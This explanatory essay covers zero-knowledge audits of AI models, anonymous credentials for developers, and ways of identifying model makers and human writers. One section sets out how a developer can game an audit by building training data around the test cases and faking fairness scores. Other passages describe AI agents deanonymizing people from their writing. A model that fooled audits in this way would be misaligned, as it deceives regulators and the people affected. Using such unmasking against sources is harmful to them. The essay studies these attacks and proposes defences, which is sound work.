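No program can check whether a developer has met a rule that says something must be done "adequately", so an auditor has to read documents, question staff, and sign an opinion. The developer can put that opinion in a credential that hides the developer's name, but a hospital checking the credential still depends on the auditor's judgement.

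### Proving a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use proofs of inference to certify test results. The developer runs its model on a test, proves that the model produced each answer, and bundles the proofs with a hash of the weights. Anyone can then score the answers and confirm that they all came from the same model. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same weights.

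The full bundle for a model that reads handwritten digits is under 100 megabytes, but it contains every answer the model gave, and a rival could train a copy on them. The answers could also reveal things the developer didn't mean to publish. If a company advertised the overall accuracy of its face recognition system, the individual answers might show that it works much better on white and male faces. South and colleagues describe a further proof that checks all the others and releases only the score. This protects the developer but would also hide the gap between groups, so an auditor who wants to check for one has to ask for separate scores for each group from the start.

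Scaramuzza and colleagues work through the case of a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model.

1. The bank commits to the model and records which proof system it chose and why.
2. It commits to a set of inputs that the regulator has approved.
3. It proves that the committed model calculated a particular score from one of those inputs.
4. The auditor checks the proof and answers "compliant" or "non-compliant".

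The tests used small models. For a network with 7,800 parameters, built for a public set of German credit records, generating the proof took 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds. The proof was 21 kilobytes.

The word "compliant" suggests more than the proof shows, which is only that the approved model calculated the score, not that the model treats borrowers fairly. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave the auditor to check where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches the regulator's requirement, and whether the bank's live service runs the committed model. The whole-number version used in the proof can differ from the original by up to 0.1%, which might matter to an applicant at the cut-off.

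### Proving how a model was trained

To prove what was left out of the training data, a developer has to prove how the model was trained, because a test score can't show this. During training, the software repeatedly runs the model on a few examples, works out how much each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts every weight slightly.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that proves these steps.

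1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. Public random numbers set the order in which the training uses the examples, since a developer could otherwise influence the model by choosing the order.
3. The developer proves each adjustment of the weights.
4. It publishes a commitment to the final weights.

An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted works or a check that a social network isn't suppressing certain posts. The developer publishes the result with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

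Training needs more precise arithmetic than answering questions does, because each adjustment is small and rough rounding can erase it. Earlier systems rounded every division down, but ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number. To prove that 17 divided by 10 rounds to 2, the developer shows that 2 × 17 + 10 = 20 × 2 + 4, and that the remainder, 4, is between 0 and 19. Rounding to the nearest number raised accuracy by up to 11%.

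An audit with ZkAudit cost as little as $10 for a small model that recommends films and $108 for a small model that classifies images. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it accepts whatever data the developer commits to, including deliberately corrupted data.

Each training step needs its own proof, so the total proving work grows with the length of training. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes Kaizen, a system that merges the proofs of all the steps into one short proof. This saves the verifier work, but the developer still has to prove every step. Kaizen took 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. zkDL proves one step for a network of that size in tens of seconds, but large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

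*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this cost by proving facts about the finished model only. The auditor first chooses a measure and a passing range. The developer then commits to the weights, the auditor picks the test texts, and the developer proves the model's result on them. The measure can be accuracy on a task, a refusal rate or the gap between two groups. It can also be how well the model predicts a particular passage, because unusually good predictions suggest that the model has memorised it. But poor predictions don't prove that the passage was missing from the training data.

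For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, zkLLMPoT's estimated proving time is 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. A 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds. Checking a proof takes under half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. These figures are less reliable than those for Sable and FlashProve because Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on made-up numbers and added the times, instead of proving a real model's output from start to finish.

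Proving mathematically that a large model's training data left out medical records still takes too much computation to be practical. Secure hardware could provide evidence for the same claim with much less computation, if the regulator trusts the chip.

### How a model can pass and still break the rule

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that saves money by denying claims and whose model must pass an accuracy audit. After the auditor sends some test claims, the insurer commits to its model and training data. It then proves that it trained the model correctly on that data and that the model judges the test claims correctly. Every proof is valid, but the insurer cheated by making up the training data after seeing the test claims.

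Suppose one test claim is for $3,000 from a 40-year-old, and the right decision is to pay. The insurer puts this claim in the training data with the right answer, then adds near-copies with ages of 39 and 41 and amounts of $2,999 and $3,001, all marked "deny". A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, then learns to pay this claim and deny its neighbours. Luck and colleagues prove that if the insurer does this for every test claim, the tree will pay only claims that almost exactly match one in the test.

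The cryptography worked, but the audit relied on assumptions that the cryptography doesn't cover. A proof about a test set is sound for that set but doesn't establish anything about other cases. A score carries over to new cases only if the developer fixed its model before seeing the test. Proving that the model was trained correctly doesn't help either, because the developer chooses the training data.

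Luck and colleagues tried the attack on six public datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. In the most extreme result, a model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new cases from the same source. They also faked fairness with a similar method. The model approved men and women at almost equal rates in the audit but decided new cases almost entirely by sex.

An auditor might ask for a proof that the training data resembles the test data. Attackers evaded this check by adding extra copies of the test cases to the training data, and two standard statistical tests never detected the forgery.

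The attack is weaker on neural networks. On American employment data, a network averaged 88.8% in the audit and 69.8% on new cases. Luck and colleagues call their evidence on neural networks preliminary, and they didn't test language models. But training on the test works on any model that can memorise, and it would probably work against South and colleagues' certificates, which use public tests.

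Another version of the attack doesn't require seeing the test. Differentially private training adds random noise to limit how much any single record influences the model, and developers choose the amount of noise assuming that each person's record appears once. If a developer copies one patient's record 50 times, the record can have up to 50 times as much influence, but a proof that the developer followed the training method would still pass.

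Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes. Three are open to attack, and three more are open to attack if the auditor uses a public dataset. Of the three that resist attack, two keep checking the model while people use it. The other requires the developer to commit to the model before seeing the test and to pay a deposit, which the developer loses if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

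### Committing first and testing afterwards

In every audit under Luck and colleagues' fix, the developer first commits to its model, the auditor then draws new test cases at random, and the developer proves its score on them. Since the developer commits before seeing the test cases, it can't adapt the model to them.

The auditor can draw stronger conclusions by testing more cases. Suppose the rule allows an error rate of 5%. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, the auditor passes any model that gets at most 7% wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less would fail less than once in 1,000 audits, and a model with a true error rate above 9% would pass less than once in 1,000. Both figures come from the bound 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of cases and δ is the margin, which gives 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. Halving the margin while keeping the same bound takes four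 times as many cases.

A developer could make a new commitment and try again after each failure. After 1,000 attempts, a model that breaks the rule could have up to about an even chance of having passed at least once. Auditors should therefore limit attempts and publish how many each model took.

The developer sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones every time. The auditor could avoid this by running the test in secure hardware, as in Attestable Audits. Luck and colleagues also suggest continuous checks on real users' queries.

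Their guarantee applies only to cases like those the auditor drew. If the questions all resemble exam questions, a developer could train its model to behave well on exam-like questions and badly elsewhere, even without seeing the questions in advance. The repair also doesn't fix the attack on private training, because that audit has no test cases to draw. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would expose copies, but they leave the design to future work.

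### A certificate that hides which model answered

Suppose several developers want the hospital to try their models without knowing who made them, and the hospital will accept only models that have passed the auditor's safety test. They could combine the repaired audit with the methods for hiding within a group:

1. Each developer commits to its weights and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws 10,000 new questions, and the developer proves its score.
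3. The auditor signs a list of the commitments that passed, without the developers' names.
4. When a model answers the hospital, its developer proves that the answer came from weights on the list, without revealing which ones.

In step 4, showing the listed commitment would link all the developer's answers, so the developer needs a new commitment to the same weights each time. zkLLMPoT's commitments allow this because they consist of curve points. The developer multiplies a public point G by each weight and adds a random multiple of another public point, H.

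In numbers modulo 101, let G = 9 and H = 30. A model with a single weight of 4 and a random multiplier of 2 has the commitment 4 × 9 + 2 × 30 = 96. The auditor's list contains 96 and another developer's commitment, 93. To answer the hospital, the first developer adds 3 × 30 to 96 and gets 186, which is 85 modulo 101. The new number is still a commitment to the weight 4, and the developer uses it for only one answer.

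The hospital subtracts each listed commitment from 85, which gives 90 and 93 modulo 101. The developer knows that 90 is 3 × 30. With real curve points, the developer couldn't find the multiple of H for the other difference, because the two models have different weights. It therefore gives an either-or proof that it knows the multiple for one of the two differences. It completes the evidence with a proof of inference under the new commitment.

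Each party would learn and trust different things:

- **The auditor** knows each developer's name, score and model shape but never sees the weights. It can't tell from a proof which listed model answered the hospital. It relies on the proof software and on its supply of new questions.
- **The developer** sees the test questions after committing, and later the hospital's prompts. It trusts the auditor not to reveal its name and to list only real models, since it can't hide among dummy entries.
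- **The hospital** learns that a listed model wrote the answer. It trusts the auditor's choice of test, the auditor's signature and the proof software, but doesn't have to trust any developer.

The table gives rough costs for a 13-billion-parameter model, calculated from published speeds.

| Step | Cost | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | About half an hour on one A100, once per model | Prototype |
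| Prove the score on 10,000 questions | About 15 days on one A100 at zkLLMPoT's speed, with 512 tokens per question; about a day on one H100 at FlashProve's, for one-word answers | Proofs of whole tests demonstrated on small models |
| Sign the list | Milliseconds | Standard technology |
| Prove a 512-token answer | About two minutes with zkLLMPoT; about 12 seconds with Sable | Sable works but doesn't hide the weights; zkLLMPoT is timed only in parts |
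| Prove that the model is on the list | 64 bytes per listed model, plus a new commitment of at least 5 MB per answer | Old method, untested on model weights |

These parts have not been tested together and are not yet compatible. zkLLMPoT, FlashProve and Sable use different commitment formats, so the developer would have to use one system for both the audit and the answers. Sable's proofs leak parts of the weights, so the developer would also need a second proof that the first is valid, with the commitment and the auditor's signature among its hidden inputs. The hospital would need the full commitment of every listed model, which would total at least 250 megabytes for 50 models. A developer can hide only among listed models of the same shape.

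If the auditor later found a fault in a model, it could remove that model from the list, and the developer could no longer produce proofs for that model's new answers. But the hospital would not know which of its past answers came from the faulty model. Camera makers face the same problem with anonymous photos.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require the developer to identify itself and let officials see some of its secrets.

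Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that rates people's creditworthiness, must enter its name and contact details in an EU database. Most of the database is public, though entries on uses such as policing and migration are not. Authorities can demand the technical documentation and training data and, if other checks are not enough, the source code, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

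California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models. The laws' main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also requires them to register. SB 53 lets a developer black out trade secrets in what it publishes if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years.

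Anonymity would add little here, because these rules cover only a few large companies, which sell their models under their own names. Proofs could still help where these laws leave outsiders relying on a company's word. A database entry doesn't show that a customer is using the registered model, but a proof of inference or a hardware report could, if the entry included a commitment to the model's weights. A developer that redacts its test results could commit to them and prove that they meet the limits in its published framework. In Europe, a proof might answer some of an authority's questions without a request for source code, so the authority would have fewer secrets to protect from theft.

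People affected by a model's decisions usually have no right to inspect it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers a funder that uses AI to assess grant applications. A rejected applicant or an appeals board might want evidence that the funder used the model it declared. The paper proposes secure hardware because, in April, mathematical proofs still took too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. Sable and FlashProve have since made such proofs practical for single decisions.

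Hiding the developer's name is more useful in voluntary arrangements such as the hospital's comparison. The hospital could compare the bidders without knowing their names, then ask the winner for its name and EU database entry before signing a contract.

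## What can still identify the maker, and when anonymity should be lifted

A developer can prove that some model on the auditor's list wrote an answer without revealing which one. But the hospital can paste the answer into another AI model and ask who wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A zero-knowledge proof hides only information outside the statement being proved, and the content is part of that statement. The prison source could also attach a valid anonymous proof to a video that shows their reflection in a window.

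### Measuring an anonymity set

Counting the members of an anonymity set overstates the protection if some members are likelier than others. Entropy takes this into account. If the verifier gives the candidates probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy. Five equally likely developers give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If one developer accounts for 60% of outputs and the other four for 10% each, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 4 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.77 bits, the same as for about 2^1.77 = 3.4 equally likely developers.

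The real market looks similar. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the world's AI assistant users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Digital Applied (2026). If all other assistants count as one more developer, the entropy is 1.78 bits. Shares of users are only a rough guide to shares of outputs, but with only a handful of companies, there can't be much uncertainty about the maker however one counts.

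A source who could be any of a million equally likely phone owners has 19.9 bits of anonymity. The prison source starts with far less, because the management already knows where the video was filmed. If 200 people work there, that leaves 7.6 bits. If one in ten owns the right phone, 20 people remain, or 4.3 bits. If a quarter of those were on duty at the time, five remain, and the source is no more anonymous than one of five developers.

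A source can also be easy to identify even when entropy is high. Suppose the management thinks one guard is 50% likely to be the source and spreads the rest of the probability evenly over 1,000 other people. The entropy is about 6 bits, equivalent to 63 equally likely suspects, yet accusing the guard would be right half the time. Designers of anonymous systems should therefore also check the probability of the most likely candidate.

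### What a model's answers give away

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five leading models to name the company behind each text, without a list of candidates. In their explanations, the five models cited small habits, such as GPT leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude putting spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixing curly and straight quotation marks. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five, almost always identified the three biggest companies but identified the other eight only 35% of the time. It mistook nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. A smaller developer may therefore stay hidden while a larger one is blamed for its output.

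The hospital can do better by choosing the questions. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Suppose model A said "petrichor" in six of eight tries and model B in none. Parikh adds 0.1 to every count so that no answer is treated as impossible, which makes "petrichor" 6.1/0.1 = 61 times as likely to have come from A as from B. Multiplying such ratios across questions identified the right model 28% of the time with five answers and 92.5% of the time with 40.

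Hidden instructions from the developer lowered the accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, but asking 31 questions four times each brought it back above 90%. The instructions can also help identify the maker. A one-line question used 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, which suggests that Grok 4.7 has a long fixed text in front of every prompt.

Other tests need even less. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, and could tell from a single reply which of 51 models had written it 92.7% of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 165 models using replies of one token each, for under $35 in total. When its test of whether a model is the one claimed is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject equally often, each error rate is 7.3%. All these methods compare a model with recorded samples, so they can't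 recognise an unreleased model. But its writing may still reveal the company. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed texts from OpenAI and Google models released after it.

#### Unmasking Ox Alpha

On 20 August 2026 an anonymous developer put a model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Users made about 300 attempts to get the model to name itself, and all failed. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, used a different procedure, which mostly avoids relying on what the model says:

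1. Find archived copies of the model's listing, to see its specifications at launch.
2. Compare these with the marketplace's catalogue. Of 422 models, 48 accepted the same length of input, six of those had the same limit on output, and adding the reasoning settings and the types of input left one. In bits, the uncertainty fell from 8.7 to 2.6 to zero.
3. Send the same texts to the anonymous model and each candidate, and compare how many tokens the marketplace counts.
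4. Check the result against the model's behaviour, such as how it handles images.

Step 3 works because developers split text into tokens in different ways. If two models split text identically, their token counts for the same prompt should differ by a constant amount, the difference in length between their hidden instructions. One short text came to 102 tokens on Ox Alpha and 27 on the model it turned out to be, and one long text came to 198 and 123, a gap of 75 both times. Three unrelated models also showed constant or nearly constant gaps on short texts, but not on long ones.

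By 23 August, Xi's measurements of Ox Alpha pointed to the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese company Zhipu, which confirmed three days later that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. This was the only full blind test, and Xi didn't publish a prediction beforehand. The procedure can also fail against a determined developer. In a controlled experiment, a relay that falsified the token counts passed step 3, and only the model's own statements about its identity exposed the switch.

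#### How much a developer can hide

The hospital could remove some of these clues from its comparison by sending every answer through one relay that gives all bidders the same limits and hides the token counts. Disguising the style is harder. A developer could have a second model rewrite each answer, but a proof of inference covers the exact text, so the developer would have to prove the rewriting too. Multiple-choice questions with correct answers would show less of a model's habits than open-ended questions.

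A fingerprint is weaker evidence than a proof. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that similar behaviour doesn't establish that two models have the same weights. A developer can therefore deny a match, but even a suspicion would be enough to bias a comparison meant to be blind.

### Writing style

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it. Claude named Piper. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that a friend got the same result on another computer, and that Claude also recognised a school progress report and a 15-year-old college application essay. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, had a similar experience with 1,132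 words of an unpublished novel.

Such stories may mislead, because people rarely report wrong guesses. A commenter on *claude knows who you are*, an online discussion of similar tests, imagined a thousand people trying this each week and only the ten successes making the news. Claude did not name Piper's friends who had published little, although for one of them it guessed two other members of the same private chat group.

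Controlled studies show that AI models can identify a text's writer, though not consistently. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or their writers' names, so no model could have memorised them. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of the reviews from the text alone. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised the figure from 55% to 76%. On newly published texts, it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence, so someone using it could ignore its less confident guesses.

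How well a model can identify a writer depends on how much of that person's writing it has probably seen. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people with none. Opus 5.5 didn't name the writer of any of 91 stories by authors it didn't know. A prison guard who has never published anything is therefore fairly unlikely to be identified by a stranger with a chatbot. The prison's managers are a greater risk because they have a staff list and years of incident reports to compare with an anonymous statement.

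An AI system that can search the web can identify a writer from facts in the text as well as from its style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 people who had linked their accounts on a technology forum to their real names, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify them. It correctly identified 226, was wrong about 25 and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. People who link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

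#### Rewriting as a defence

Rewriting a text with AI hides some writers better than others. After Desai and colleagues had a Gemini model disguise the style of private peer reviews, Opus 5.5 and the Gemini model named about 15% of the writers, down from about 41%. But for 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, it still correctly attributed 27 or 28 after rewriting, down from 32. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more targeted defence, in which an agent first identifies the features that give the writer away and then uses them to guide the rewriting.

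This defence conflicts with proofs of human authorship. Condrey's software proves facts about how a person typed a particular text, so a writer who wants that proof can't have an AI rewrite the text afterwards.

Writing style can also point to the wrong person. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users who were familiar to the model and whom it had already identified from real comments. For 45% of these users, the model attributed at least one of its imitations to the real user. An employer who relied on such a match might punish someone whom a colleague had framed.

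### Times, files, networks and logs

Every published video reveals a time and a place where the source was present. If the source films a second beating on another shift, and again only a quarter of the staff were on duty, the list of five suspects shrinks to one or two. Unlinkable signatures don't prevent this, because management can assume that the same person filmed both. Lermen and colleagues cite a study of phone records in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people. The newsroom can make the source harder to identify by delaying publication and leaving out the date, though this also gives readers less to check.

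A file can still identify its source after someone deletes the metadata. The pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint pattern in every picture. Forensic examiners can match that pattern to other pictures from the same camera, such as those on a guard's public social media page. Shrinking and compressing a picture weakens the pattern, so publishing the edited picture with a proof that the edit was permitted can protect the source in a way that publishing the original would not. The height of the camera, a voice off screen or a cracked lens may be just as revealing.

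Network records can identify the sender even when the file doesn't. Whoever runs the local network can still tell that a source is using Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student emailed bomb threats through Tor, and the FBI found him by checking who had used it on the university's network shortly beforehand. A guard who uploads a video over the prison's network could be just as easy to find.

Issuers' logs create a similar risk. Suppose the auditor issues a credential at 14:00 and the hospital receives an anonymous proof at 14:02. The cryptography hides the link between them, but if the hospital tells the auditor when the proof arrived, the auditor can guess whose credential it was. Developers should fetch credentials well in advance, preferably on the same schedule as other developers.

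### The dispute over tracing makers

People who want a way to lift anonymity point to harms that removing the content doesn't repair. A fraudster whose fake video is taken down can make another. Police who find abuse imagery need to find its maker because a child may still be in danger. If an anonymous model gives a hospital dangerous advice, someone has to fix the model and compensate the patients. Xi notes that users of an anonymous model can't tell which rules cover their data or who runs the service.

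AI agents make the problem worse. Otsuka and colleagues found that no country or region had a liability framework for autonomous agents, which have no legal personhood. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run many instances at once, so identifying the model doesn't identify the instance that did the damage or the person who launched it. If both the maker and that person are anonymous, the victim has nobody to sue.

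Opponents reply that others will steal any power to unmask people or force its holders to use it. Piper, who is gay, argues that societies easily make it impossible to admit to reasonable opinions and decent lives, and calls anonymity "the only protection for the outcast". The same power that exposes a fraudster would expose whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse, for whom Desai and colleagues consider identification especially dangerous. Rivest and colleagues rejected group signatures for a cabinet leak with this risk of exposure in mind.

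Both dangers have precedents. In 1995, after a complaint from the Church of Scientology, Finnish police made the operator of anon.penet.fi, which forwarded messages without the sender's name, reveal a user's address. The operator closed the service the next year. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in a Greek phone network listened to the prime minister and about a hundred others by using wiretapping functions built into the network's equipment for the police.

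The case for a tracing power also depends heavily on whom it would reach. A criminal can make abuse imagery with an open model at home and never sign it, and few victims of a fake invoice expect a signature. People who want strangers to believe them, including the prison source, do need signatures. Tracing could help with signed forgeries, but if a forger had taken over somebody else's phone, as Buchanan's attack would allow, it would lead to the wrong person.

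Investigators can also use any of the leaks described in this section, as the Harvard case shows. That weakens the argument that anonymous signatures prevent investigators from catching criminals. But careful criminals avoid those leaks, and a frightened source may not know how to.

### Splitting the power to unmask

One compromise is to split the group manager's opening key between two organisations, such as a court and a press council. In the earlier toy example of a group signature, which used arithmetic modulo 101, the manager's keys were 2 and 3, the signature contained 60, 70 and 32, and opening it gave 5, which identified the member. Now the court holds 40 and 90, and the council holds 63 and 14. The shares add up to the manager's keys, because 40 + 63 = 103 and 90 + 14 = 104, which are 2 and 3 modulo 101.

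1. The court calculates 40 × 60 + 90 × 70 = 8,700, which leaves 14.
2. The council calculates 63 × 60 + 14 × 70 = 4,760, which leaves 13.
3. They combine the results: 32 − 14 − 13 = 5.

Both organisations must take part each time a signature is opened, so a thief would have to break into both. If the organisations generate their shares of the key separately, no one ever holds the whole key.

Splitting the power to open signatures between two organisations helps less against a government that can compel both. Putting them in different countries would protect the source better, but it would also delay an investigator who is trying to find a child. The source wouldn't know if the two secretly opened a signature, and would have to trust at least one of them for as long as the keys existed. The organisations could replace their keys every year and destroy the old ones, so that they could open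 each signature only for a limited time. A future quantum computer could still open signatures of this type without a key, so a source who needs lifelong anonymity should not use them.

### Withdrawing content without naming anyone

A second compromise lets an authority mark content as unreliable without learning who made it. Apple's revocation record comes close, but it links photos to sensors, and so potentially to their owners. The hospital can avoid that by having each developer attach its nullifier for the comparison to every answer. If a model proved faulty, the hospital could discard every answer with the same nullifier.

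The hospital needs to group the answers by bidder to score them, but grouping also makes fingerprinting easier, since 40 answers known to come from one model reveal far more about its identity than 40 answers that might come from ten models. Parikh's results suggest that a bidder should expect a curious hospital to identify a well-known model.

Withdrawal works better for mistakes than for crimes, because it can warn readers about a forged photo but doesn't remove copies or stop the forger. An authority should have to publish its reasons and hear objections before withdrawing anything, to limit the misuse that Apple's critics feared.

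### Anonymity for creators but not for developers

The third compromise treats the two kinds of maker differently. Developers are so few that anonymity hides them poorly. One unsafe model can harm many people, and the largest developers already have to identify themselves to regulators. A company that loses its anonymity usually faces questions and perhaps a fine, whereas the prison source could lose their job or freedom.

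Naming the developer reduces a creator's anonymity, but usually not by much. If assistant use among prison staff matched the worldwide shares, a label naming ChatGPT would remove 1.1 bits of anonymity and one naming Claude would remove 3.3. With 200 possible authors, the Claude label alone would leave about 21. That reduction matters in a prison, but hardly at all among a million people. A label naming a tool with a dozen users would reveal far more about the creator, so small developers might need a shared label.

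The line between developer and creator isn't always clear. A person who adapts an open model at home to translate banned books is a developer, but may need protection as much as any source. A government that runs a network of fake local news sites is a creator, and readers have good reason to want its name. A rule based on what makers do would work better than one based on which role they are assigned. For example, it could require anyone who sells a system for medical or credit decisions to give their name.

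Temporary anonymity for developers can still be useful, since a hospital comparing bids can't favour a famous developer if it doesn't know the names. The split key suits this case well, because the auditor could hold one share and a court the other. Each bidder would sign its answers with a group signature and stay anonymous during the comparison. If a patient came to harm, the auditor and the court could together identify the developer whose model gave the advice. Unlike the prison source, a developer that disliked those terms could decline to bid.
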